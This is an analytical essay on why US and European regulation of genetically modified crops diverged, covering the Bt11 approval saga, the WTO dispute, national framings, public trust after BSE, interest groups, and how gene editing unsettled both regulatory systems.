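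Syngenta sought permission for European farmers to grow its Bt11 maize, which kills certain caterpillars and tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. *Political Influences on Biotechnology-based Innovation for European Agriculture* (Mastroeni, Mittra and Tait, 2019) traces the application through the EU approval process using the company's own files. Syngenta was a partner in the project, and the authors think European regulation has given too little weight to scientific evidence, but the dates and votes do not depend on that opinion.

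The French authorities received the dossier on the maize in 1996, and American agencies cleared the same maize by the end of that year. The EU approved it for import in 1998, but the application to grow it had to start again more than once as France and then the EU reorganised their regulators. In 2003 the French authority accepted the evidence and sent a favourable opinion to the Commission and the other member states.

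The authorities of eleven countries replied with 73 questions and comments. Mastroeni and colleagues classed 41 as requests for more data or clarification, 17 as challenges to the rigour of Syngenta's studies, 13 as references to other research, and two as simple disagreement. Germany sent 19 and Italy 14. The counts show that nobody had settled in advance how much evidence would be enough. Motive cannot be inferred from them, because a country could request data either to get the answer or to delay the decision.

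EFSA answered the objections and concluded in 2005 that the uncertainty and the likely environmental effects were low. Member states then raised further questions about monitoring, and some rejected EFSA's opinion. In 2007 the Commission, whose environment commissioner Stavros Dimas was sceptical of GM crops, drafted a refusal. The draft cited the precautionary principle and listed points that the Commission considered scientifically uncertain. EFSA reviewed the literature again in 2008 and repeated that the maize was safe for the environment. By 2009 the Commission had changed its position and proposed approval.

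In this case, national authorities applied precaution in their questions during the assessment, and the Commission applied it in its decision afterwards. The Commission's guidance, issued in 2000, allows precaution where a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with "sufficient certainty". Mastroeni and colleagues complain that this phrase leaves room for interpretation. EFSA and the Commission read the same studies but disagreed about whether they determined the risk with sufficient certainty. Two years later, the Commission adopted EFSA's position.

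National representatives voted on 25 February 2009, thirteen years after the first submission.

| Vote on growing Bt11 | Countries | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 6 | 91 |
| Against | 12 | 127 |
| Abstained | 7 | 95 |
| Did not take part | 2 | 32 |

A qualified majority required 255 of the 345 votes, and neither side came close. Mastroeni and colleagues report that the Commission had no legal duty to decide at the time, and the application remained undecided.

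A decision now requires the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and member states still usually fail to reach that majority either for or against a proposal. When the committee vote deadlocked, the proposal used to go to the Council. Since 2011 it has gone to an appeal committee, also made up of national representatives. If that committee deadlocks too, the decision returns to the Commission. The Commission then generally approves imports, while applications to grow a crop have tended to stay undecided.

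The assessment of a second Syngenta maize, the glyphosate-tolerant GA21, was delayed for another reason. The Czech environment ministry, which carried out the environmental assessment for EFSA, was supposed to finish in six months, but it had the clock stopped three times for a total of 715 working days while it sought more information. The main dispute was over which rules should cover farmers' use of the herbicide. Syngenta regarded overuse of glyphosate as a matter for the separate rules on herbicides. The ministry thought part of it belonged in the approval of the crop and asked for better monitoring and a guide for farmers. No field trial could have resolved this, because the two sides disagreed about what the assessment should cover.

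### The case at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between its members. American officials said they wanted to discourage other countries, especially developing ones, from copying the European approach. The three countries relied mainly on the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. It lets countries choose their own level of protection, but they must base restrictions on a risk assessment and handle approvals without "undue delay". Article 5.7 permits provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

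According to Howse and Horn's *European Communities*, the three countries challenged the general halt, the delays to individual products, and bans that member states had imposed under the safeguard clause on products the EU had already approved. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. It said each delay had its own explanation, such as a need for more information, and defended the national bans as provisional precautions.

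The panel issued its reports in September 2006. The WTO (2006) summarised the findings:

- The EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which caused undue delay.
- Delays to 24 of the 27 individual products were also undue.
- None of the national bans rested on a proper risk assessment, so they were presumed to lack sufficient scientific evidence.

The panel rejected several broader complaints about the moratorium, including the claim that the EU should have based it on a risk assessment. According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a legal blog's summary of the interim report, the panel did not consider the moratorium itself a measure regulated by the SPS Agreement, because it had only affected how the approval procedure operated.

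According to InforMEA, a United Nations website on environmental treaties, Article 5.7 did not justify the bans because nothing in the record showed that there was too little evidence for a risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products and found them safe, so the Commission's lawyers were defending the bans against the conclusions of their own side's experts. Howse and Horn think the panel could have been more understanding, because some of the governments had seriously re-examined the science. But they concede that deferring to Europe was hard in this case because its own regulator had reached the opposite view.

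The panel also left much undecided. It stated in its interim report that it had not examined whether GM products were safe, whether they were "like" conventional ones, or whether Europe had the right to require approval before sale. It did not rule on whether assessing products one by one complied with WTO law. In the final report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel surveyed the debate over whether precaution had become a general principle of international law, called its status "unsettled" and declined to take a position. A critic could cite the ruling against Europe's delays and national bans, but not against its technique-based trigger.

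### Framing inside the risk assessment

Winickoff and colleagues published their article while the case was pending, and had themselves submitted the *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004) to the panel. They argue that nobody can assess risk by science alone, because assessors must make choices that cannot be settled by data. An assessor who counts only human deaths, for example, gives no weight to illness or wildlife. Their other examples, drawn from an expert panel of the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, include whether to study a product under best practice or typical use, and whose exposure to measure. Two competent teams may therefore obtain different estimates from the same evidence.

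The dispute over GA21 fits this argument well. The crop may look harmless if assessors assume that farmers follow the instructions for glyphosate, but if they assume ordinary farming, its risks include overuse of the herbicide and resistant weeds. *Biotechnology and Empire* (Jasanoff, 2006) gives an American example of how such assumptions fail. USDA allowed ProdiGene to test maize that produced a pharmaceutical protein, on condition that the company kept the field isolated the following year. The isolation failed, and an unknown quantity of the maize was harvested with about 500,000 bushels of soya beans.

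Mastroeni and colleagues think society should debate which risks it will accept and what it wants to protect, and scientists should then measure risk against those goals. They accept that values enter European assessments in practice but see this as a fault. They argue that people who object to corporate power or the character of farming have had nowhere else to raise those objections, so they phrase them as questions about data. This plausibly explains some of the 73 questions on Bt11. But their proposal does not fully answer Winickoff and colleagues, because someone must still choose between best practice and typical use even after a full public debate about goals.

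The implications for the trade case are less clear. Winickoff and colleagues wanted judges to look for protectionism instead of enforcing a single standard of sound science, and to let Europe rely temporarily on Article 5.7. They admit that this could make protectionism easier, so they would accept only transparent and accountable regulation. Their argument gives a government good grounds for producing its own assessment with different assumptions. It is a much weaker defence of banning an approved product without producing such an assessment, which the panel found the member states had done.

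### National bans on cultivation

Howse and Horn point to another part of the ruling, in which the panel held that a restriction with purposes outside the SPS Agreement might still be lawful under other trade rules that do not require a scientific basis. A government might therefore do better to state its ethical or economic objections openly than to present them as findings about risk.

Since 2015, Directive 2015/412 has let EU member states ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop on their territory for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or socio-economic effects. The socio-economic reasons can include the cost of keeping GM and other crops apart. Governments may also cite local biodiversity and landscape, provided that their reasons do not conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. Under the old safeguard clause, only a risk to health or the environment could justify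 a ban.

The EU let countries opt out of growing GM crops mainly to end the deadlock in Brussels over approvals. According to Mastroeni and colleagues, it expected countries to vote for approvals more readily if they could keep the crops out of their own fields. Seventeen countries, along with regions of two others, used the opt-out in its first year, but the voting pattern did not change. Governments that opposed GM crops evidently did not want to approve them for their neighbours either. The Commission also proposed national opt-outs for GM food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal.

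European farmers grow only one GM crop, Monsanto's insect-resistant maize MON 810, which the EU approved in 1998. They planted about 130,000 hectares of it in 2017, nearly all in Spain and the rest in Portugal, and about 100,000 hectares in 2020. Even the 2017 area was less than 0.1 per cent of the world's GM area.

The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, mostly for animal feed and mainly from Brazil, the United States and Argentina, where GM varieties predominate. In the United States, they made up 94 per cent of the soya crop in 2017, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology*. The feed is labelled, but meat, milk and eggs from the animals that eat it do not have to be. A European shopper can therefore avoid almost all labelled GM food and still depend on GM crops indirectly. This dependence helps explain why the Commission treated imports differently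 from cultivation. Refusing new soya varieties could have deprived livestock farmers of feed, whereas few people depended on planting a new maize.

### What outside pressure changed

The dates suggest that the trade case played only a modest role in ending the moratorium, though the two are often linked. The five blocking governments had named their conditions in 1999, four years before the complaint. The revised directive took effect in October 2002 and the new labelling rules in April 2004. In May 2004 the Commission granted the first new approval since 1998, for a Bt11 maize that people could eat but farmers could not plant. The trade panel reported two years later. The complaint may have made the Commission more willing to use its powers, but approvals resumed when the conditions set within Europe had been met.

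Trade had a clearer effect on a smaller rule. In 2009 the EU turned away 180,000 tonnes of American soya because it contained traces of three GM maize varieties that the EU had not approved. This led to a 2011 regulation that tolerates very small traces of such varieties in animal feed while their approval is pending.

Outside pressure therefore led to minor changes in practice but did not change the form of regulation. The larger changes came from within the EU and mostly strengthened the process-based approach. The technique used to make a crop still determined whether it was regulated as GM through the moratorium, the WTO ruling and the 2015 reform, until the EU separated some gene-edited plants from other GM crops in a 2026 regulation.

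The governments that opposed Bt11 still objected to GM crops, regardless of what EFSA thought of their objections, so this persistence is not yet evidence of lock-in. The voting rules favoured inaction on cultivation, as Pierson expects of political institutions. This kept individual crops out of the fields, but it does not by itself explain why the law singled out genetic modification.

| Feature | The 1990 directive | After the 2015 reform |
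|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The technique, with mutagenesis exempt | The same, extended to food and feed made from GM crops |
| Timing | Before field trials and sale | The same, with monitoring after sale and ten-year approvals |
| Burden of proof | Developer shows safety | Developer shows safety |
| Grounds | Health and the environment | Also "other legitimate factors" for food and feed, and social, economic and land-use reasons for national planting bans |
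| Decision-maker | National authorities, or the Commission and Council if they disagree | The Commission, after EFSA's opinion and a vote of member states; each country can ban planting on its own territory |

The arrangement in the last row gives elected politicians more formal power than they have under the American system, but in practice they use it mainly in decisions about planting. When they cannot agree on an import, the decision usually falls to the Commission, which relies on EFSA's opinion.

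## Why the two systems diverged

American and European regulators began with similar scientific advice. *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the mid-1980s the emerging rules on both sides of the Atlantic largely took the same approach, assessing the physical risks of engineered organisms case by case. Clear differences appeared only towards the end of the decade. If the same advice led to different laws, something other than the science must explain the difference.

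The two systems diverged in what triggered regulation and in how strict it was, and these differences may have different causes. In 1990 Europe made the use of genetic modification the trigger for regulation, while the United States relied on existing product laws. After 1998, Europe stopped approving GM crops for several years, while American farmers planted more and more of them. Britain applied the 1990 directive permissively at first and cautiously by the end of the decade, so strictness changed there even though the trigger did not.

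### Product, process and programme

Jasanoff compared the United States, Britain and Germany in a 1995 chapter, *Product, process, or programme*. The chapter treats regulation as a kind of social contract that sets the terms on which a society accepts a technology's costs and risks in return for its benefits. *Trading Uncertainties* (Jasanoff, 2008) explains why the terms differed. In her account, each country has settled expectations about how far the state or the market should deal with the consequences of innovation, how governments should obtain expert advice, and what kind of proof citizens want before believing an official claim. She calls the last of these a nation's "civic epistemology". When biotechnology blurred familiar categories, officials and citizens fell back on these expectations, and one description of the technology came to seem more natural than the others.

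The market had a larger role in the United States. Congress failed to pass a comprehensive law on genetic engineering in the late 1970s. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, and the Bayh-Dole Act encouraged universities to pass discoveries on to companies. The Reagan administration then generally favored deregulation. The most influential experts were leading molecular biologists, who described genetic engineering as precise and predictable. Those who accepted that description had little reason to regulate the technique, since regulators could deal with a dangerous product when it appeared and injured people could sue. According to Jasanoff, Americans also trust an expert claim more if its opponents could challenge it openly, so lawsuits help settle doubts as well as award damages.

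In an example from Ely and colleagues, environmental groups feared that pests would evolve resistance to Bt, which organic growers also use as a spray. The groups campaigned, and 73 plaintiffs led by Greenpeace and two other organisations sued. In 1998 the EPA moved to require farmers to take steps against resistance. The campaigners won by raising a specific problem with one kind of product, and the rest of the system did not change.

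The British state supports innovation but also pays for its failures, for instance through the National Health Service, so officials have reason to be careful about new risks. They rely on respected individuals and committees to reach a consensus. In the 1990s their advisers included ecologists and environmentalists, who raised more uncertainties about GM crops than American assessors thought relevant. Jasanoff adds that the British public expects evidence that ordinary people can see for themselves, which helps explain the government's later farm-scale trials of GM crops. People with these expectations saw genetic engineering as a new process that nobody yet understood well.

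Germans also debated the politics of the technology. Memories of past abuses made many of them wary of an alliance between science, industry and the state, a concern the Green Party pressed. In 1987, three years before the Gene Technology Act, a parliamentary commission of inquiry reported on the opportunities and risks of genetic engineering. According to Ely and colleagues, the Germans soon came to see intense public conflict, like that over nuclear power, as a greater risk than physical harm. They responded with legislation that set firm boundaries. A 2004 law, for instance, required a national register of GM crops and made farmers who grew them pay for contaminating their neighbours' fields.

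Jasanoff links each framing to the institutions that settle uncertainty in that country:

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A stream of products | A novel process | A programme joining science, technology and the state |
| What regulates innovation | The market, with courts to settle complaints afterwards | Expert bodies | Legislation |
| Things that cross familiar categories, such as frozen embryos | Encouraged | Permitted | Forbidden |
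| How controversies end | One side wins | Consensus | Reasoning from principle |
| Where accountability lies | Courts | Parliament and administrators | Legislature |

Britain and Germany framed genetically modified crops differently, but their rules had the same trigger because both countries had to apply the European directive. Germany's distinctive concern with political power appeared in other features of its rules, such as the grounds that counted and the importance of legislation. Twelve governments chose the trigger together, and an account of national cultures does not directly explain how they agreed on it.

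### Embryo research as a test

Jasanoff developed her account from the regulation of biotechnology in the 1980s and early 1990s, so its fit with the early crop rules is unsurprising. Research on embryonic stem cells, which are taken from very early human embryos and can develop into many kinds of tissue, is a harder test. If the national patterns hold generally, we would expect the United States to have left the research to private initiative, Britain to have allowed it under expert supervision, and Germany to have set strict legal limits.

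A British law of 1990 permits research on embryos up to about 14 days old, licensed by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. At around that age a thickened line of cells appears, the forerunner of the central nervous system. Most biologists regarded development as continuous, but everyone could observe the line, and philosophers, politicians and the public accepted it as a limit. German law forbids researchers to create or destroy embryos. In 2002 the German parliament allowed them to import stem cells, but only those that already existed by a fixed date, so that no one would destroy an embryo for German research.

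American policy is harder to fit into this pattern. In *Citizens At Risk*, Jasanoff (2002) contrasts two votes from 2001. In January the House of Lords voted overwhelmingly to let scientists create embryos for research, and in July the US House of Representatives voted to ban all cloning, including cloning for medical research. In August President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to about 60 existing cell lines. When the House voted 238 to 194 in 2005 to extend funding to research on spare embryos from fertility clinics, he threatened a veto.

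Jasanoff replies that Bush was holding together an electoral coalition that included opponents of abortion. Most polls showed that the public disagreed with his policy, and some prominent Republicans disagreed with it too. Her explanation is plausible, but it brings in party politics to explain the one case where national culture predicts the wrong result. She also describes politicians as selling the rhetoric of "life" to voters, which stretches the idea of a market so far that almost any American policy would fit it.

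A better defence is that Bush restricted public money but left private research alone. American fertility treatment followed the same pattern. Private clinics decided which genetic tests to offer, and many advertised a choice of the baby's sex. British clinics needed a licence, while German doctors could create no more than three embryos and had to implant them all. On this reading, the United States passes about half the test.

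The British public rejected GM crops more firmly than most of Europe but accepted some of Europe's most permissive rules on embryo research. The public kept its trust in the embryo authority but lost trust in the agriculture ministry, which can explain both responses in a way that a general fear of biotechnology cannot.

### What the public thought

*Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared European and American opinion surveys and examined press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. The European survey questioned about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries in 1996, and the American survey followed a year later. The Irish Times reported, in *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*, that Europeans felt threatened by genetic engineering and distrusted its regulators. Americans were much more supportive of GM food and of their regulators, even though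 they knew less of the textbook science. Ignorance therefore seems a weak explanation for European objections.

The surveys came six years after the European directives and more than ten years after the Coordinated Framework, so they cannot show that public opinion produced the rules. The rules may have influenced opinion instead. The differences also depended on how biotechnology was used. *Biotechnology and the European public*, by Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues, describes a further survey in November 1999, which found that Europeans had become more opposed to GM food but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. But genetic modification ranked only ninth of eleven concerns among EU citizens that year, at 18.1 per cent, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, and opinion on it varied more between countries than opinion on any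 of the others.

Americans were more worried about GM food than their regulations suggest. *Regulatory diversity*, Erik Millstone's review of Jasanoff's work for Issues in Science and Technology, cites an FDA survey from the end of the Clinton administration in which about 74 per cent of Americans wanted labels on food with GM ingredients. The administration, which opposed labelling, never published the result. In another survey in 2000, 57 per cent said such a label would make them less likely to buy the food. These figures probably overstate the demand for labels, because people often say they want more information when an interviewer offers it. But they suggest that labels in the 1990s might have given American food companies some of the trouble that European ones had.

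Focus groups give a better idea of how people reasoned. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), a study funded by the European Commission, drew on focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and on interviews with officials, companies and campaigners about what they believed the public thought. Focus group participants knew little about recombinant DNA and relied instead on what they knew about human error and how institutions behave. They took uncertainty for granted and did not demand zero risk, but they objected when officials denied it. Once someone admitted the uncertainty, they wanted to know why anyone needed the product.

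The results were overwhelmingly similar in all five countries, even though the researchers had expected national differences. This fits poorly with a simple version of the cultural account, because if Britain and Germany had framed GM crops in deeply different ways, ordinary British and German people should have talked about them differently. Their institutions may still have handled the same concerns in different ways, which is closer to what Jasanoff argues. The study included no Americans, so it cannot show whether these concerns were distinctively European.

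### Mad cow disease and lost trust

Many people blame European hostility to GM crops on mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. For years the British government said that the disease posed no threat to people. In 1996 it admitted that eating infected beef might have caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. An inquiry later found that official experts had concealed their uncertainty. Foods with unlabelled GM ingredients also reached British supermarkets in 1996, so officials had to vouch for a new kind of food just after they had been wrong about beef.

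Britain's record supports this explanation. Ely and colleagues write that until the 1990s Britain was as permissive as the United States about field trials and food imports. After 1996 the public turned against GM food, although Tony Blair's government firmly supported the technology. The government created a new food agency and a broader advisory commission, ran the farm-scale trials and held a national debate called *GM Nation?*. In 2004 it approved one herbicide-tolerant maize and refused two other crops. The basic European trigger for regulation stayed the same throughout, and the political culture changed little, so the crisis is a strong candidate for the cause of the shift.

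Jasanoff argues in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* that the original mistake also had an institutional cause. The agriculture ministry was responsible both for helping the beef industry and for judging whether its products were safe. American environmentalists had succeeded in separating similar roles in the 1970s, when pesticide regulation moved from the USDA to the new EPA. Europe later gave risk assessment to a separate food authority for the same reason.

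The crisis cannot explain the European trigger, however, because the directives came six years earlier, and the Danish gene law and the German ruling against Hoechst were older still. Jasanoff argues that even in Britain, scientists and policymakers were more cautious than their American counterparts before the crisis, and that the idea of regulating only products never took hold. This need not contradict Ely and colleagues, since a government can require an assessment for every engineered plant and then approve most of them.

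Marris and colleagues list ten "myths" that officials and companies believed about the public, including the claim that BSE (mad cow disease) caused the public's distrust. Their participants had drawn lessons from BSE and many other affairs, and BSE seems to have confirmed a view they already held of how institutions behave. But they said this several years afterwards, and it is hard to report accurately how much you trusted officials before a scandal.

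Other failures had also damaged trust. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* cites the HIV contamination of blood supplies in the 1980s, which led to criminal convictions of officials in Western Europe and Japan. But the United States also had contaminated blood, so a regulatory disaster is evidently not enough to turn a country against GM crops. Mad cow disease may have mattered more because it involved food and because new GM foods arrived at almost the same time.

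### Companies, farmers and retailers

Alternatively, the framings may merely have served the groups that promoted them. American biotechnology companies wanted to sell products without a new approval system, so they described genetic engineering as familiar and precise. University biologists wanted to continue their research and had new opportunities to profit from it. Once farmers adopted the crops, they and the grain exporters also had a stake in light regulation. Bereano and Kraus's *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods* puts American agricultural exports at the time of the dispute at $50 billion a year, more than 7 per cent of all US exports.

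Fewer groups in Europe had reason to defend GM crops. Farmers there had barely started growing them. Makers of conventional insecticides could expect to lose sales to insect-resistant maize. Supermarkets bore most of the risk of a consumer boycott, while the benefits of cheaper pest control went to seed companies and farmers, many of them abroad.

Retailers provide the best evidence for this explanation. Companies did more to keep GM food off European shelves than any ban did. Millstone reports that European food manufacturers were willing to use GM ingredients, especially cheap ones, and that shops were willing to stock the products. But after the EU introduced a labelling requirement in 1997, consumers indicated that they would not buy the labelled food, retailers refused to stock it, and manufacturers had to find other ingredients.

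But the retailers changed their behaviour after the rule changed. The label let shoppers avoid GM food, which turned public unease into a commercial risk. So regulation helped create the interest that later supported it, a process close to the increasing returns that Pierson describes. This sequence cannot explain why European governments singled out genetic engineering in 1990, before any shop sold GM food.

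The timing also weakens the case that farming interests shaped the original American choice. When the White House wrote the Coordinated Framework in 1986, growers and grain exporters had no GM crops to defend. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that farmers worldwide planted 4 million acres of GM crops in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000. Farming interests can therefore help explain why the framework lasted. Biotechnology companies did exist in 1986, and the White House said openly that it wanted to help them, so their influence on the original choice is much harder to dismiss.

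European biotechnology companies wanted lighter regulation too, but did not get it. Millstone notes that they asked for the review of the 1990 directive because they expected it to relax the rules, and the directive that replaced it in 2001 was markedly tighter. The German chemical company BASF sold its GM potato, Amflora, in Germany in 2010 and 2011, met protests and almost no demand from farmers, stopped marketing it in 2012, and moved the business to the United States. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic had similar aims, so those aims alone cannot explain why only the American ones succeeded. Part of the explanation must be that their arguments persuaded American officials, and framing may help explain why.

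### Voting rules and trade protection

The EU's voting rules gave opponents several veto points, stages where a minority can stop a decision. Five governments were enough to deny new crops a qualified majority in 1999, and split votes later left applications undecided for years. These rules explain the persistent deadlock over growing GM crops better than any account of culture does, because the governments disagreed with each other and the rules let that disagreement block decisions.

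Veto points explain the 1990 directives poorly, because new legislation also has to get past them, and a system that favours inaction should produce few new laws. The argument works better for the United States, where Congress had considered a comprehensive law and failed to pass one. Officials who doubted that Congress would act had a practical reason to use existing statutes, whatever they thought of genetic engineering. This can explain the use of the plant pest laws and the odd results that followed, but not why the Framework presented products as the right thing to regulate in principle.

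Electoral systems mattered as well. Jasanoff notes that European environmentalists needed seats in parliament to advance their aims, whereas Americans could form single-issue groups, organise locally and sue. The German Greens could therefore turn opposition to biotechnology into pressure for legislation. She also points out that all such explanations take institutions as given, so they cannot easily explain change. British policy on GM crops changed between 1995 and 1999, for example, although parliament worked in much the same way.

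Protectionism alone does not seem to explain the divergence, although American officials implied that Europe's concern about safety was an excuse for it. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a halt to approvals kept out mainly foreign products and cost European farmers little at first. But there were no commercial GM crops for Europe to exclude in 1990. A protectionist policy would later have blocked imports and let domestic farmers use the new seeds, whereas Europe went on importing GM soya for animal feed and kept most GM crops out of its own fields. Some of the companies that lost business were also European. Jasanoff rejects protectionism as a single explanation because policies varied too much between European countries and between uses of biotechnology. Italy, for example, was sceptical about both GM crops and biomedical research, while France, like Britain, was more relaxed about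 the medical uses.

### Whether Europe was simply more cautious

The divergence over GM crops might also be part of a broader change, in which Europe became more cautious about risk and the United States became less so. If so, the framing of biotechnology would need no special explanation. Jasanoff's comparisons of other risks allow a rough check of this idea. They draw partly on a four-country study of chemical regulation that she published with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen in 1985.

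| Risk | Which side acted earlier or more strictly |
|---|---|
| Cancer-causing chemicals, 1970s and 1980s | United States |
| Lead in the air | United States |
| Chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer | United States |
| Sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain | Europe, by the late 1990s |
| GM crops | Europe |
| Embryonic stem cells, around 2001 | Germany and the United States, compared with Britain |

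These cases rule out the idea that Europe has always been more precautionary. They cannot show which side was more cautious overall, because scholars chose them as interesting contrasts rather than at random from all regulated risks. They fit better with a shift over time, since most of the American examples are older than the European ones.

But the shift came too late to explain the original choice. In the 1980s, American officials gave chemical carcinogens their highest priority and also decided that GM crops needed no new law. The environmental movement had repeatedly beaten the chemical industry, but in Jasanoff's words it "failed to influence American biotechnology policy in any dramatic manner". Politicians dismissed proposals for a law on genetic engineering as a new Luddism. Since the United States could be so strict about traces of pesticide, its choice on GM crops must have come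 from how Americans understood biotechnology in particular, rather than from a general indifference to risk. The broader shift may still have contributed to Europe's tougher rules from 1999 onwards.

### How much framing explains

Framing explains what triggers regulation and which grounds for a decision are acceptable better than it explains how strict the rules are. The competing explanations mostly concern events after 1990, when Europe already had a technique-based law. For the earlier period, the strongest alternatives are lobbying by American companies and the difficulty of passing a law in Congress. Both probably mattered, but they pushed in the same direction as the product framing, so the American case alone cannot separate their effects from those of framing. European governments adopted a technique-based law even though the industry wanted the opposite and legislation was difficult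 to pass there too. The most likely reason they thought genetic engineering needed its own law is a shared belief that the technique posed a distinct kind of problem.

Jasanoff's original chapter also shows that nobody could have predicted the European halt of 1999 from the framings alone. In 1995, she wrote that biotechnology had gone from moratorium to market in twenty years, almost simultaneously in Europe and North America. The three framings were already in place by then, and all three countries seemed to be accepting the technology. Mad cow disease, the 1997 labels and the voting rules explain the halt much better.

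Ely and colleagues tested how stable the three cultures were, using documents from 1986 to early 2021 and 57 interviews with regulators, companies, campaigners and others. They found considerable continuity and describe the American product-based approach as a form of lock-in. But each country had also borrowed from the others. Britain added ethical and social questions of the German type in the early 2000s, and the American labelling law of 2016 defined the foods it covered partly by the technique used to make them. These changes happened without any obvious change in civic epistemology. Ely and colleagues attribute them to "opportunity structures", the social, legal and political conditions that allow a public argument to happen at a given time. Cultural habits may therefore limit how a country argues about a technology without determining the rules it adopts.

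All of this is hard to measure, as Jasanoff acknowledges. She writes that many scholars see political culture as merely what is left when other explanations have failed. She criticizes the rival explanations as ad hoc because they rely on economics for one country and history for another. That is a fair criticism of anyone who picks the cause after seeing the result. But several causes may have been at work, and a tidier explanation is not necessarily more likely to be true.

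In at least some countries, there is evidence of how risk was framed before the rules were written. The German inquiry of 1987 came before the Gene Technology Act, and American biologists described their methods as precise before the White House published its Framework. The British evidence is weaker because the ecologists whom Jasanoff credits with widening the debate had their main influence in the 1990s, when the European directive already applied. The most useful evidence for the directive would be records of what the twelve governments said about genetic engineering before they negotiated it.

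Germany's ban on MON 810 maize shows that legal texts alone do not explain why the two systems diverged. Farmers had grown the maize there from 2005 to 2008. In February 2009 the Greens proposed a general ban on growing GM crops, citing public resistance as a prominent reason, but parliament did not support them. A few weeks later the authorities banned MON 810 on the ground that it might harm other species, including insects, which was the kind of reason EU law then required. Ely and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of protests also influenced the decision. The parliamentary record from those weeks contains a much wider argument, absent from the ban, about whether Germans wanted the crop at all.

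## How gene editing reopened both systems

When officials wrote the American rule of 1987 and the European directive of 1990, genetic engineering meant moving genes between organisms. Gene editing often changes a plant without moving genes. CRISPR/Cas9, the best-known editing tool, combines an enzyme that cuts DNA with a short guide molecule that leads the enzyme to a matching sequence. When the plant cell repairs the cut, it often loses or adds a few nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. That is usually enough to disable a gene. A breeder can also introduce a particular new sequence by supplying a template for the cell to copy.

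Many laboratories start by inserting a gene for the cutting enzyme into the plant, often with *Agrobacterium*. After the enzyme cuts the plant's DNA, they cross the plant and keep the offspring that inherited the edit but not the inserted gene. These offspring contain no foreign DNA, and the edited gene may be identical to one that arose in nature or through conventional breeding.

Gene editing causes opposite problems for the two triggers. Europe's trigger depends on the technique, so it covers edited plants that inspectors cannot tell apart from exempt ones. USDA's depends on recombinant DNA and a link to a plant pest. A finished edited plant may have neither, so it can escape review even if its trait is new and troublesome. Gene editing causes less difficulty for Canada's rule, which depends on whether the trait is new.

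### Edited plants outside the American rule

Developers who were unsure whether the 1987 rule covered their plant could ask USDA's plant health agency, APHIS, through its "Am I Regulated?" procedure. In 2016 APHIS told Yinong Yang of Pennsylvania State University that it would not regulate his white button mushroom. Yang had used CRISPR to delete a few nucleotides from a gene for an enzyme that turns mushrooms brown. The mushroom contained no DNA from a plant pest, and APHIS had no reason to think the mushroom itself was a plant pest.

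Other developers received similar letters. In 2018 the agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, announced that USDA did not plan to regulate plants that traditional breeding could have produced, as long as they were not plant pests and were not made using them. The exemption existed in practice before USDA wrote it into the regulations. It followed from a definition officials had drafted for other plants, and they had never decided that gene editing was safe as a class.

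### The SECURE rule

APHIS had been trying to replace the 1987 rule since 2004, before CRISPR gene editing existed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts these attempts. The Plant Protection Act of 2000 had given USDA wider power over noxious weeds, which it defines as plants that can harm, among other things, crops, livestock, public health or the environment. This definition covers much more than harm to plants and doesn't depend on where a plant's DNA came from. USDA's inspector general urged APHIS in 2005 and again in 2015 to include this power in its rules on engineered plants.

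A 2008 proposal would have done so. It drew more than 88,000 comments, and APHIS withdrew it in 2015. A second proposal, in January 2017, combined the weed power with an exemption for engineered plants that breeders could have produced by traditional methods or by mutagenesis. APHIS argued that the existing rule could miss harmful plants made without a plant pest. The second proposal drew only 203 comments, but APHIS withdrew it within the year, citing concerns that it would hinder innovation and create two inconsistent regulatory systems.

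USDA's third attempt succeeded in May 2020 with the SECURE rule, short for "Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient". The rule exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could also achieve, such as a deletion, the substitution of one base pair, or the addition of a gene already found in the plant's gene pool. It also exempted combinations of plant, trait and mechanism of action (the biochemical process by which the DNA produces the trait) that APHIS had already reviewed and cleared.

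Other engineered plants went through a "regulatory status review", in which USDA assessed whether the plant could plausibly pose a pest risk. A new herbicide-tolerant grass made with a gene gun would have needed this review even without plant-pest DNA, so on this point the SECURE rule was stricter than the one it replaced. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) cites a USDA average of about 41 days for certain reviews and notes that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants.

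The rule still applied only to engineered plants, so APHIS first considered how a plant was made and then looked mainly at its trait. The rule did not include the authority over weeds that had been the original reason for the reform.

### Why the court annulled it

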